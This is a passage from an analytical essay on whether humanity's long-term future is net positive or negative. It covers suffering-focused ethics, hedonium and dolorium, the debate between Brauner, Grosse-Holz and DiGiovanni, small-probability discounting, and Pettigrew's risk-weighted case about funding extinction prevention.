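Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of a lexical threshold is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. If a future of any length will contain some tortured lives, then on this view an empty universe would be better. The philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, arguing that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world painlessly.

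Some people accept that an empty universe would be best. Knutsson, who doesn't believe in positive welfare, thinks the best population size is zero. He argues that many of the supposed paradoxes of population ethics arise only because philosophers treat such conclusions as unacceptable from the start. He particularly admires Wolf's proposal to rank outcomes by how much misery they contain and use other principles only to break ties. He also reports that others are untroubled by the conclusion that an empty world is best, such as Robert Huseby, who argues that it follows from a plausible view of welfare.

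Vinding offers several ways to soften the objection, one of which is that someone who counts other bads, such as premature death, frustrated plans and violations of rights, can oppose destroying a paradise to prevent one mild pain, because the destruction would be worse than the pain. This argument works for one mild pain but not for the futures in this debate. Suppose that destroying the world now would prevent 10^25 lives of extreme suffering. To outweigh those lives, the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would each have to be as bad as about a million billion of them.

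He also asks us to imagine that nobody exists yet, and that we could create a paradise only by making one being suffer. Declining to create it seems much less terrible than destroying it, which suggests that part of the horror comes from the killing. But the disagreement remains, since many people would still think it a great loss if the paradise never existed.

Knutsson's 2021 paper *The world destruction argument* gives the most direct answer to utilitarian critics, arguing that classical utilitarianism faces an objection at least as strong as theirs. If killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings produced the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. So critics can't reject negative utilitarianism for permitting mass killing and then adopt a theory that also permits it. But this reply concerns what people may do. It leaves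 open whether an empty universe would be better, since the universe in his example is refilled with happy beings.

Ord also objected that strict negative utilitarianism can favour outcomes that are worse for everyone. If everybody would gladly accept a pinprick for a year of joy, a strict negative utilitarian would still rather they had neither. Knutsson can avoid this objection because, on his view, there is no positive welfare, so people lose nothing by missing the joy. But he then has to claim that people who would accept the trade are wrong about what makes their own lives better.

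Mogensen emphasises that his conclusion is only about which populations are better, not about what people should do. People may have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on total value, and rights may forbid killing whatever the total is. Vinding insists on non-violence. These points don't settle whether a donor should fund work that makes extinction less likely. Spending the money on something else violates no one's rights, so a donor who thinks an empty universe would be better has much less reason to fund that work.

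### A near-perfect paradise and a small hell

Another objection to minimalist views doesn't involve an empty world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* describes a choice between a very large population of extremely happy lives, each with one slight bad, and a much smaller population in which every life is as hellish as possible. If only bads count and they add up, enough slight bads are worse than the hell. For example, if a hellish life is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a billion hellish lives are as bad as 10^21 pinpricks. A paradise of 10^22 people who each suffer one pinprick would be ten times worse.

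Minimalists reply by pointing to what the alternatives imply. If happiness can make up for any suffering, a world of blissful lives is worse than a world with any number of hellish lives plus enough barely good lives. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the implications of minimalism are less repugnant. Vinding makes a related point in an essay answering the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. As the Center presents it, allowing torture to prevent a vast number of tiny pains is hard to accept, but allowing it to create a vast number of tiny pleasures is arguably worse.

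Many people would probably agree with that comparison, because the tiny pains at least have victims. The comparison gives someone who already adds up small amounts across large populations a reason to prefer minimalism, but it doesn't make the small hell a good choice. A minimalist can avoid choosing the small hell by holding that no number of pinpricks is as bad as one hellish life. But this puts a threshold between two kinds of suffering, and the argument from a sequence of small steps applies fully to that threshold.

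## Whether the case holds when happiness and suffering count equally

A threshold can make a future net negative whatever else it contains, but only for people who accept the threshold. Someone who thinks that a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering, so that N is 1, needs evidence that there will be more suffering than happiness. What counts as evidence depends on what "equal" means, because the word covers three separate assumptions:

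1. Equal weight: a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering. This is what N = 1 means.
2. Equal peaks: the best experience that is physically possible is as intense as the worst.
3. Equal cost: a joule of energy can produce as much happiness as suffering.

Giving happiness and suffering equal weight is a moral judgment. Whether they can be equally intense, and whether they take the same energy to produce, depends on how minds and machines work, and the answer to either could be no even if equal weight is right. If a civilisation spends the same energy on happiness and on suffering, and a joule produces three times as much suffering as happiness, the total is negative even at equal weight (N = 1).

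A higher peak intensity also need not mean more feeling per unit of energy. Knutsson points out that a machine built to produce as much pleasure as possible need not produce very intense pleasure, since many milder pleasures might add up to more. If the worst pain is 100 times as intense as the best pleasure but takes 100 times the energy, then equal amounts of energy produce equal amounts of pain and pleasure. A difference in peak intensity matters more when the number of minds is fixed, as it roughly is for people.

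These distinctions are less clear without a natural unit of feeling. Anthis notes that someone who measured feelings by the energy they take could restate the claim that suffering takes less energy to produce as the claim that a unit of suffering is larger. The arguments below assume that people can at least roughly agree when a pleasure and a pain are the same size.

Some estimates are negative even when happiness and suffering count equally, including Fish's total for 2021 and the totals from most of Anthis's scoring methods. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people much like us settle other planets and take animals along. The expected value was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, because happy people dominated the total, and negative when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals did. One person counts as much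 as 86,000 bees by neuron count, but only about 290 by the square root. They had low confidence in several other inputs, any of which could change the sign again.

### Each source and its counterpart

Every proposed source of suffering has a counterpart that would produce happiness. If the two count equally (N = 1), the case depends on which side of each pair is larger.

The suffering of farmed animals is weighed against the happiness of the people they feed. On Fish's figures, the suffering of 3.6 chickens offsets the happiness of one person, so suffering outweighs happiness if settlers keep more chickens than that per person, or an equivalent number of other animals, as people on Earth already do. Farming is the best-documented source of a negative balance, but it is a poor guide to a settled galaxy, where most minds may never eat.

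Counting happiness and suffering equally means weighing wild animals' suffering against their enjoyment. Spreading ecosystems, or simulating them accurately, would add more suffering than happiness if the average hour of a wild animal's life is worse than neutral. The evidence is too weak to tell whether it is.

Researchers and war planners need simulations with realistic creatures, which would feel whatever real ones feel. People who run simulations for company, for entertainment or out of kindness have a reason to make the simulated lives good, though some entertainment is cruel. If happiness minus suffering averages −0.1 per unit of computing for realistic creatures and +0.5 for lives designed to be good, total suffering exceeds total happiness only if the realistic simulations get more than five times as much computing.

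The counterpart to suffering subroutines is happy ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, crediting Carl Shulman, list reasons why evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. Animals cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be sharper for them to learn as much from it. An animal can also lose more offspring through one deadly injury than it can gain through any one meal or mating. And pleasure has to fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. These reasons need not apply to a designed program.

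But an indifferent designer might still include both happiness and suffering. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* (Reducing Suffering), Tomasik says he remains very confused about why animals need both. He also thinks it unlikely that our robot descendants would care enough to build minds that run on pleasure alone.

One possible reason to give a program both happiness and suffering is that it saves energy. Suppose that feelings take energy in proportion to their strength, and that a program's results are 2, 3 and 7, equally often. Rewarding each result in full takes 12 units of feeling. If results above 3 bring happiness and results below it bring suffering, the feelings are −1, 0 and +4. That takes only 5 units, and happiness exceeds suffering by 3. If the results are 3, 7 and 8, measuring from 7 takes the least energy. It gives −4, 0 and +1, so suffering exceeds happiness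 by 3. On this model, suffering exceeds happiness if most work goes steadily and occasionally fails badly, as a lot of work does.

People have to keep promises that work, but they have to carry out threats only when they fail. If people make equal numbers of threats and promises of the same size, and nine in ten of each succeed, they produce nine units of happiness for each unit of suffering. But a threat that works uses almost no resources, so people can threaten far more than they could promise. Suffering exceeds happiness here if threats are more than nine times as large as promises. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect conflicts involving threats to use few resources, because such conflicts leave everyone worse off.

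For one of their calculations, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on cruelty. DiGiovanni considers that too optimistic and would put the ratio at 10 at most. Even at 10 to 1, this spending would produce more suffering than happiness only if a joule spent on cruelty produced more than ten times as much suffering as a joule spent on altruism produced happiness.

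If an AI that reverses our values and one that gets them right would pursue their goals equally well, expected suffering exceeds expected happiness only if the first is more likely. Tomasik's milder example is an AI that fills space with slightly faulty minds. When happiness and suffering count equally (N = 1), that outcome would be bad overall only if those minds have bad lives on average.

If happiness and suffering count equally, suffering created as a by-product is a more plausible source of a negative balance than deliberate cruelty. The pessimistic case then requires by-product suffering to be large and deliberately created happiness to be small. Shulman's argument about the most efficient ways to produce pleasure and pain makes that combination hard to defend.

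### Hedonium and dolorium

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts from how little of the energy in the universe goes into feelings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point about the human body, which uses about 20% of its energy on the brain, only a fraction of that on conscious experience, and only a fraction of that on the most intense moments. Hardware built to do nothing but feel pleasure could be vastly more efficient. Shulman called it hedonium, and called the equivalent for pain dolorium. If a galactic civilisation spent a fair share of its resources on either, all its people, animals and working computers would hardly affect a hedonistic utilitarian's total. The total would be roughly

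expected hedonium × pleasure per joule − expected dolorium × pain per joule.

Shulman's default is that the two rates are equal. Whatever makes a feeling count, such as its connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, seems to demand as much from the hardware for pleasure as for pain. He accepts that the pain of a deadly injury may be more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm, but he attributes this to how evolution uses feelings to steer behaviour. An engineer making hedonium would set pleasure to the maximum.

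If the rates are equal, the future is good as long as we can expect somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thinks even weak benevolence could be enough, or a few selfish agents turning themselves into hedonium.

A worked example gives the odds that hedonium needs. Suppose the rest of the future, including all its farms, simulations and subroutines, comes to −1, which concedes the previous argument to the pessimist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone makes dolorium, and that dolorium would get as much energy as hedonium would. The expected value is positive if

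chance of hedonium > (1 + 1% × badness of dolorium) / value of hedonium.

If hedonium used a tenth of all energy and produced 1,000 times as much feeling per joule as the average elsewhere, it would be worth +100.

| Value of the hedonium, if someone makes it | Chance needed if pain and pleasure cost the same | Chance needed if pain is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 11% | 20% |
| +100 | 2% | 11% |
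| +1,000 | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| +10,000 | 1.01% | 10.01% |

As hedonium becomes more valuable, the rest of the future eventually has almost no effect on the total. For happiness to balance suffering, hedonium then has to be only slightly more likely than dolorium if both take the same resources to produce, and ten times as likely if suffering takes a tenth of the resources. If nobody would ever make dolorium, a 0.1% chance of hedonium worth +1,000 would be enough to bring the total to zero.

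The example relies on somebody wanting hedonium. Most people value more than pleasure, and few would want to turn a galaxy into machinery for producing it. But few would want dolorium either, and those who did would probably be outnumbered by people who liked the idea of making others happy.

A comment under Shulman's post gives the pessimist a better reply. If competing groups spread through space without much coordination, natural selection will favour those that spend their resources on copying themselves. Hardly anyone would then make either substance, and the future in the example would stay near −1.

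The same comment argues that the two amounts would rise and fall together, because a rival can threaten to make dolorium only if someone powerful cares about suffering. That link doesn't give suffering the advantage. If every hedonium project attracted a threat on the same scale, and one threat in ten ended in dolorium, there would be ten times as much hedonium as dolorium.

### Is suffering easier to produce?

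In another comment under the post, the writer Gwern disputed the idea that pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce. Gwern argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may outnumber pleasant ones too. Gwern added that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because damage is common and easy to detect in one spot, and that a designer of artificial minds needn't copy this arrangement.

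Shulman's reply seems right for hedonium, since nobody would make it by choosing a state at random. Gwern also argued that minds with goals about the outside world can be satisfied only by arranging that world well, which takes a lot of energy. This is a serious problem for people who value satisfied preferences, but not for people who value only pleasure, since a pleasure machine doesn't need to know anything about the world.

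Knutsson asks what the units of pleasure and pain are. He imagines someone asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons", units of fear, or "pridons", units of pride. Nobody could answer without knowing what one of each is, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain.

He also points out that Shulman compares only how much pleasure or pain finished hardware produces per joule. It could be easier to make the hardware or write the software for pain than for pleasure. A difference in design costs would matter less as people made more copies, but a difference in the cost of each copy would persist. If hedonium cost 1,000 units to design and dolorium cost 1, and every copy of either cost 1 unit to make, the gap would be trivial after a million copies.

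It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that equal amounts of pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce, though nobody has tested this. The doubts about units also apply to the claim that pain takes fewer resources.

The assumption that the best happiness is as good as the worst suffering is bad faces a more radical objection. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that desires and needs might be what chiefly motivate us, and that pleasure might consist in satisfying them. If so, perhaps no state is better than perfect contentment, and the best possible state is merely one with nothing wrong in it. Hedonium would then be worth nothing, however much energy went into producing it. Someone could accept this and still give happiness and suffering equal weight, but there would be no positive happiness to offset the suffering.

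Another version of the claim concerns what is worth having. Althaus and Gloor noted that most people's idea of a good life is complicated, whereas intense pain seems bad by itself. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure would be good but not very good, while a world containing only intense physical pain would be far worse than nothing. DiGiovanni uses this comparison to argue that people who think value is complex should expect most futures to contain a lot of simple disvalue and little of what they want.

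Suppose that 1% of futures are ideal and worth +100, and that the other 99% each contain 10 units of simple pleasure and 5 of suffering. A classical utilitarian calculates an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = +5.95. Someone who thinks that nine-tenths of simple pleasure is worthless calculates 0.99 × (1 − 5) + 0.01 × 100 = −2.96. For that person, an ideal future would have to be worth more than 396 for the expected value to be positive.

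The calculation is sound, but it discounts most happiness before comparing it with suffering, so it doesn't give the two equal weight in the relevant sense. DiGiovanni acknowledges in a note that the argument is less persuasive to anyone who lets simple pleasures and simple pains cancel each other out. Althaus and Gloor's concession about happy subroutines has the same implication.

### DiGiovanni's reply to the optimists

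Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their optimism on what future agents will want. They compare those agents' wishes for others with the wishes we would have after long reflection. The two could be parallel (the same), anti-parallel (opposite) or orthogonal (each side is indifferent to what the other cares about). A paperclip maximiser, for instance, is indifferent to flourishing lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think exact opposition is much less likely than agreement or indifference because the space of possible wishes is so large.

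We should therefore expect future agents to use many more resources to create what we value than what we abhor. In bad futures, most resources go to things we don't care about, so the total value is fairly close to zero. In good futures, people deliberately optimise for value, so the total can be very far above zero.

DiGiovanni wrote his 2021 rebuttal mainly to show that preventing extinction isn't robustly good. He accepts at the start that preventing extinction is likely to be good in expectation on a utilitarian view that recognises a single kind of value and gives suffering little or no extra weight. Many steps in his argument therefore rely on other moral views.

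| DiGiovanni's argument | Does it keep equal weight? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A world without any suffering, in which everyone is extremely happy, can't be worse than one in which many beings only suffer | No | Classical utilitarians deny this, if the second world also contains enough happy lives |
| Factory farming may be a precedent, since someone in 1921 who forecast that moral progress would prevent such a rise in suffering would have been badly wrong | Yes | It shows that indifference is dangerous, but not that indifference will control most resources |
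| A one-in-a-million chance of wildlife on a million planets already adds as much expected suffering as a whole Earth | No | The same sum adds an Earth's worth of animal enjoyment |
| Wiser descendants may keep our bias towards spreading life | No | Spreading life is bad at N = 1 only if the lives are bad on average |
| Competition may select for patience, which a sadist or a paperclip maximiser can have too | Yes | Patient altruists would do well too |
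| Rational agents can fail to cooperate and so lose gains from trade | Yes | Conflict destroys happiness as well as adding suffering |
| Value is complex and suffering is simple | Only in form | The argument discounts simple happiness |
| Rescuing suffering aliens won't make up for the suffering our descendants cause | No | Happiness doesn't enter the comparison |
| If aliens have a 30% chance of replacing us, they must be over 3.3 times as bad as us to justify saving humanity | No | The question arises only if our own future is negative |

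Only the arguments about farming, competition and failed cooperation give happiness and suffering equal weight. They are good reasons to expect less from the future than Brauner and Grosse-Holz do, but none is a reason to think that suffering will exceed happiness. Each could be true even if a small group of kind people creates more happiness than everyone else's indifference creates suffering.

The point about patience is the most damaging, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz drew on Paul Christiano's argument that competition favours patient agents. Like Anthis, DiGiovanni questions whether those agents would also be kind. He accepts that long-term concern and altruism tend to go together in people today, and that purely selfish people have less reason to plan beyond their own lifetimes. But a selfish dictator who could live indefinitely would have strong reason to plan for the distant future.

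Brauner and Grosse-Holz think moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because wiser descendants could make better decisions than we can and might discover sources of value or disvalue that we don't know about. DiGiovanni grants that this uncertainty should move people with strongly suffering-focused views somewhat towards preventing extinction, but replies that it should move people who weigh happiness and suffering equally the other way. He cites William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who wrote that some reasonable moral views give suffering more weight than happiness but that none gives it less.

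If you are 80% sure that N is 1 and 20% sure that it is 10, the average N is 2.8. That makes the four-future example negative, because its E is 1.7. But averaging moral theories this way is controversial, and someone who does it is no longer testing the case at N = 1.

The two sides also disagree about what their conclusions mean for donors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that work against extinction often prevents lesser catastrophes and promotes peace, which would make the future better as well as longer. DiGiovanni agrees that this counts in favour of such work, but says that someone who mainly wants more cooperation should work on cooperation directly. That advice doesn't depend on how much weight suffering gets or on whether the future is good.

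### If the best futures are hard to reach

Newer work supports part of DiGiovanni's case without sharing his moral premises. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the "Better Futures" essays from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. They think we may be much closer to the maximum on Surviving than on Flourishing. They also think that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, and that many futures that seem fantastically advanced fall far short.

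One reason is that several things may have to go right together. If a future's value is the product of five factors, and each reaches half its maximum, the future achieves only about 3% of the best possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it makes the best futures hard to reach and "easygoing" if it treats many futures as nearly equal to the best. Their example of a view with no upper limit on value is total utilitarianism without risk aversion. For a hedonist who holds this view, a happy galaxy without hedonium would achieve only a tiny part of its potential.

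*No Easy Eutopia* defines how good futures are by comparing gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. The same method can measure bad futures. A future is as bad as the best one is good if a 50–50 gamble between the two is exactly as good as extinction.

The model multiplies factors between zero and one, so it cannot represent the negative futures that worry pessimists. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, part of the Effective Altruism Forum's week on the series in April 2026, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future that achieves a hundred-thousandth of the possible value as barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

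When happiness and suffering count equally (N = 1), the difficulty of reaching the best futures affects how likely very bad futures must be to make the expected value negative. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 1% chance of the best future, worth +1, and some chance of its mirror image, worth −1. All other futures are good but achieve only 3% of the best future's value. The expected value is then negative if the chance of the mirror image is above about 4%. If the other futures achieved half of the best future's value instead, that chance would have to be above about 34%.

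Someone who thinks that great futures are rare should worry more about terrible ones, even if happiness and suffering count equally, because ordinary happiness does less to offset them. But the opposite of the best hedonistic future, worth −1, would be a civilisation that put all its resources into suffering. A civilisation that put a tenth of its resources into dolorium (matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible) would be worth −0.1, and its probability would have to be about 30% to cancel out the expected value of the other futures.

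## Small probabilities and aversion to risk

An estimate that counts happiness and suffering equally still depends on how it handles probability. Some philosophers would ignore very unlikely futures, and others would give the worst futures more weight than their probability alone implies. Either change can turn a positive estimate negative, or a negative one positive, even if the forecast and the exchange rate between happiness and suffering stay the same.

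### Leaving out the unlikely futures

In the four-future example, the utopia (a 1% chance of +9,990) adds 99.9 to the expected value. The mixed future (59%, −10) subtracts 5.9, the very bad one (10%, −499) subtracts 49.9, and the empty one (30%) adds nothing.

| Futures that count | Expected value at N = 1 |
|---|---|
| All four | +44.1 |
| All except the utopia | −55.8 |
| All except the very bad future | +94.0 |
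| Only the mixed and empty futures | −5.9 |

The third row requires dividing the very bad future into smaller possibilities, because a rule that ignores every probability below some threshold can't drop a 10% chance and keep a 1% chance. If the very bad future consists of twenty different catastrophes with a 0.5% chance each, a threshold of 0.75% removes all twenty and keeps the utopia, and the total is +94. The result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities, and the simple rule doesn't specify how finely to divide them.

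Ignoring small probabilities helps whichever side relies less on unlikely extreme outcomes. This is usually the pessimists because, as Althaus and Gloor concede, most expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures. But a forecast can also be negative only because of an unlikely catastrophe. If there is a 99.9% chance of a future worth +5 and a 0.1% chance of one worth −10,000, the expected value is about −5, and ignoring the catastrophe raises it to about +5.

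The thresholds that people have proposed are far below 1%. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea of treating very small probabilities as zero to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, and Condorcet set it at 1 in 144,768. Neither threshold would exclude the utopia in the example, but both would exclude a utopia with a one-in-a-million chance and 10,000 times the value, though it would add the same 99.9 to the expected value.

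### Should anyone ignore tiny probabilities?

The main reason to ignore very small probabilities is that otherwise our decisions would depend entirely on outlandish possibilities. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension if you hand over a little money. You are almost sure that he is lying. But if you give him any chance above zero of being honest, he can raise the offer until paying him has the higher expected value. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

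Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for rounding very small probabilities down to zero, which is that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. This applies well to forecasts of the far future, where nobody could defend a one-in-a-billion chance of utopia against someone who said one in a trillion. But choosing between those figures changes the utopia's contribution to expected value by a factor of a thousand. Zero is also a definite probability, and the evidence doesn't support it any better than the other two.

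Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the best argument on the other side, a story taken from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. You have a year to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. Then he offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in your chances, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them your chance of surviving is below 1 in 10^21. To avoid ending up there, you have to either refuse some trade, which means holding that no gain could make up for a tiny loss of probability at that point, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

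A threshold also lets a tiny difference in probability decide whether an outcome counts. If the limit is 1%, a utopia counts in full at a 1.01% chance but not at all at 0.99%. Ignoring small risks one by one can also mean ignoring a large combined risk, as with Althaus and Gloor's many unlikely routes to vast suffering. Pruss (2022) regards the long run as the biggest problem for discounting, and proposes trimming extreme values instead of deleting them. In the example of the four futures, trimming with a limit slightly above 10% at each end lowers the utopia to the next-best value, 0, and raises the very bad future to the next-worst, −10, which gives a total of −6.9.

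Kosonen shows that people who discount small probabilities can also fall into money pumps, which are series of choices that each look reasonable to them but together leave them worse off for certain. People who don't discount small probabilities can fall into them too. For example, a game might give 2 happy lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if it does so on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would rather have a ticket than any prize the game could give. If they hold a ticket to a version that gives one extra life, they know that, whatever they win, they will later pay $100 to swap the winnings for an ordinary ticket. So they would pay $50 now to prevent that swap, though they could have kept the better ticket for free.

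A third approach caps how good or bad any outcome can be. In the four-future example, a cap of 1,000 in both directions cuts the utopia's contribution from 99.9 to 10, and the expected value falls to −45.8. Any cap below 5,580 makes the total negative. Kosonen finds caps implausible in ethics, because they imply that saving some large number of lives for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving a larger number, however large.

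Kosonen also argues that discounting small probabilities wouldn't refute longtermism. One threat to longtermism is that a single donor has only a tiny chance of making a difference. If that chance counts as zero, donating to prevent extinction is worthless, and so is donating to prevent vast suffering. Donors could avoid this conclusion by considering what they achieve together, though Kosonen finds problems with that too. Beckstead and Thomas set out the general dilemma in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and extend it to bad outcomes. Anyone who lets a tiny chance of enormous happiness determine their choice has to do the same for a tiny chance of enormous suffering.

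### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Risk aversion can change the sign of the future's estimated value even if no probability is small enough to ignore. The usual defence of expected value is that the average result over many gambles comes close to it. Humanity has only one future, so this defence is weak here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), aversion to risk is one of four major challenges to the standard theory.

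The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome, then adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well:

risk-weighted value = worst value + Σ r(chance of doing at least this well) × improvement on the next-worst outcome

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p^k and k is above 1, the formula gives less weight to chances of improvement and so favours safe options. For example, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally can either see 49 for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise see none. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but with k = 1.5 it is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35, so she takes the 49.

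Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applied this formula to the future of humanity. He imagined a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works against extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. He counted only human pleasure and pain, and measured value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long happy future, 10 billion people live such lives for a billion years. The long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. The last column shows the weight each future gets if k is 1.5.

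| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | +10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | +10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, and the other three probabilities adjust in proportion. On expected value, the Happy Future Fund does about a billion units of good and the Quiet End Foundation about a billion units of harm. But with k at 1.5 or more, the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight, because the formula reduces the weight of a small chance of the best outcome and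 increases the weight of a small chance of the worst.

### The four futures, ranked from worst to best

The same method works on the four-future example. This version uses k = 2, so it squares each probability.

| Future | Improvement on the one before | Chance of doing at least this well | Chance squared | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | starting value | 100% | 1 | −499 | −499 |
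| Mixed | 489 | 90% | 0.81 | +396.1 | −102.9 |
| Empty | 10 | 31% | 0.0961 | +1.0 | −101.9 |
| Utopia | 9,990 | 1% | 0.0001 | +1.0 | about −101 |

Squaring cuts the utopia's weight from 1% to 0.01% and nearly doubles the weight of the very bad future, from 10% to 19%. The total falls below zero with far less caution than this, once the exponent k is above about 1.11. A birdwatcher with that level of caution would take 47 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100. Squaring counts the worse half of outcomes three times as heavily as the better half, and Buchak thinks the limit of reasonable caution is close to five times.

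This weighting doesn't give suffering extra moral importance. A future that was certain to contain 10 units of happiness and 9 of suffering would still be good. And if every future in the example gained 1,000 units of happiness, so that none was net negative, the method would still give the worst one 19% of the weight.

In the earlier calculation, moving one percentage point of probability from the empty future to the other three added 0.63 to the expected value. With the squared weights, the same change subtracts about 1.3. So in this example, as in Pettigrew's model, a cautious person who weighs happiness and suffering equally would judge preventing extinction to be harmful.

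### Whose caution should count?

Pettigrew's first argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves, but his second is meant to cover everyone. In his example, a climber leading a roped group must decide whether to go on but can't ask the others. Some would accept the danger and some wouldn't, and he thinks she should turn back. He concludes that people who might harm others should adopt a blend of those people's attitudes to risk, giving more weight to the cautious ones. Most people are cautious, and he expects future people to be cautious too.

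Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. The leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is in general.

They add that deferring to future people doesn't work when a choice affects who those people are. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who would be cautious and equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she could wait and have a different child, who would love risk and be certain of a merely satisfactory life. The cautious child would favour the certain life and the other child would favour the gamble, so whichever child she has, deferring to that child means that she should have had the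 other.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk, because it adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and only then adjusts for risk. Mogensen describes two people who both prefer the second of two lotteries, although their total welfare is the same whichever lottery is chosen and whichever ticket comes up. Pettigrew's method rates the lotteries as equal, so it permits choosing the one that neither person prefers.

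The obvious repair is to work out each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then add up the results. But that requires a level of welfare for each person in every outcome, and a person has none in outcomes where they are never born. Almost everyone who might live in the far future exists in only some outcomes, so the repaired method gives no guidance about them. Pettigrew replied to an earlier draft that only the attitude to risk has to be justifiable to the people affected, and that a theory of value can settle the rest. Mogensen doubts that anyone who cared about respecting people would require only that.

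These objections leave the first argument standing. A cautious utilitarian can say that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but leaves open how to choose between gambles.

### What the result depends on

Pettigrew varied his inputs. Raising the risk of extinction to Toby Ord's estimate of one in six does not change the ranking. If art, science and other achievements make the happy future more valuable, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead at k = 1.5 once they multiply that future's value by more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6, even a factor of 8 is not enough. The ranking changes more easily if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future occurs. Small improvements then put the Happy Future Fund ahead at k = 1.5, but much larger ones do not change the result at k = 2.

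The most important input is the probability of the miserable future. Pettigrew assumes it is a hundredth as likely as the happy one. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if the miserable future is less than about one 240th as likely. No evidence about the next billion years could distinguish between those two ratios. His donor is also responding to a one-in-ten-million chance, which Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored. Their thresholds would exclude the miserable future from the calculation, which removes the case for the Quiet End Foundation.

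Even a donor who accepts all of Pettigrew's numbers has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that working directly against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming could reduce the chance of a miserable future without ending humanity. In the four-future example with squared weights, moving one percentage point of probability from the very bad future to the mixed one adds about 8.9, while raising the chance of the empty future by a point, at the expense of the other three, adds about 1.3. They also doubt that a painless extinction is possible, since people will go on having children. The realistic routes to extinction, such as war or a reckless race to build advanced AI, could make a miserable future more likely.

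### Does the conclusion discredit the theory?

Many people will think that a theory recommending human extinction must contain a mistake, but the mistake could be in its attitude to risk, its utilitarian account of value or its assumption that only consequences matter. Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he hopes his paper won't change where people donate or whether they accept effective altruism.

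Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that counts more directly against the decision theory. Two planets share the same fate, with a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With squared weights, the gamble on a single planet is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so a cautious person would rather have both planets empty. People on the first planet can die out now, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to reach the second planet and prevent civilisation there. If they wait, they will die out afterwards whether or not this proves possible.

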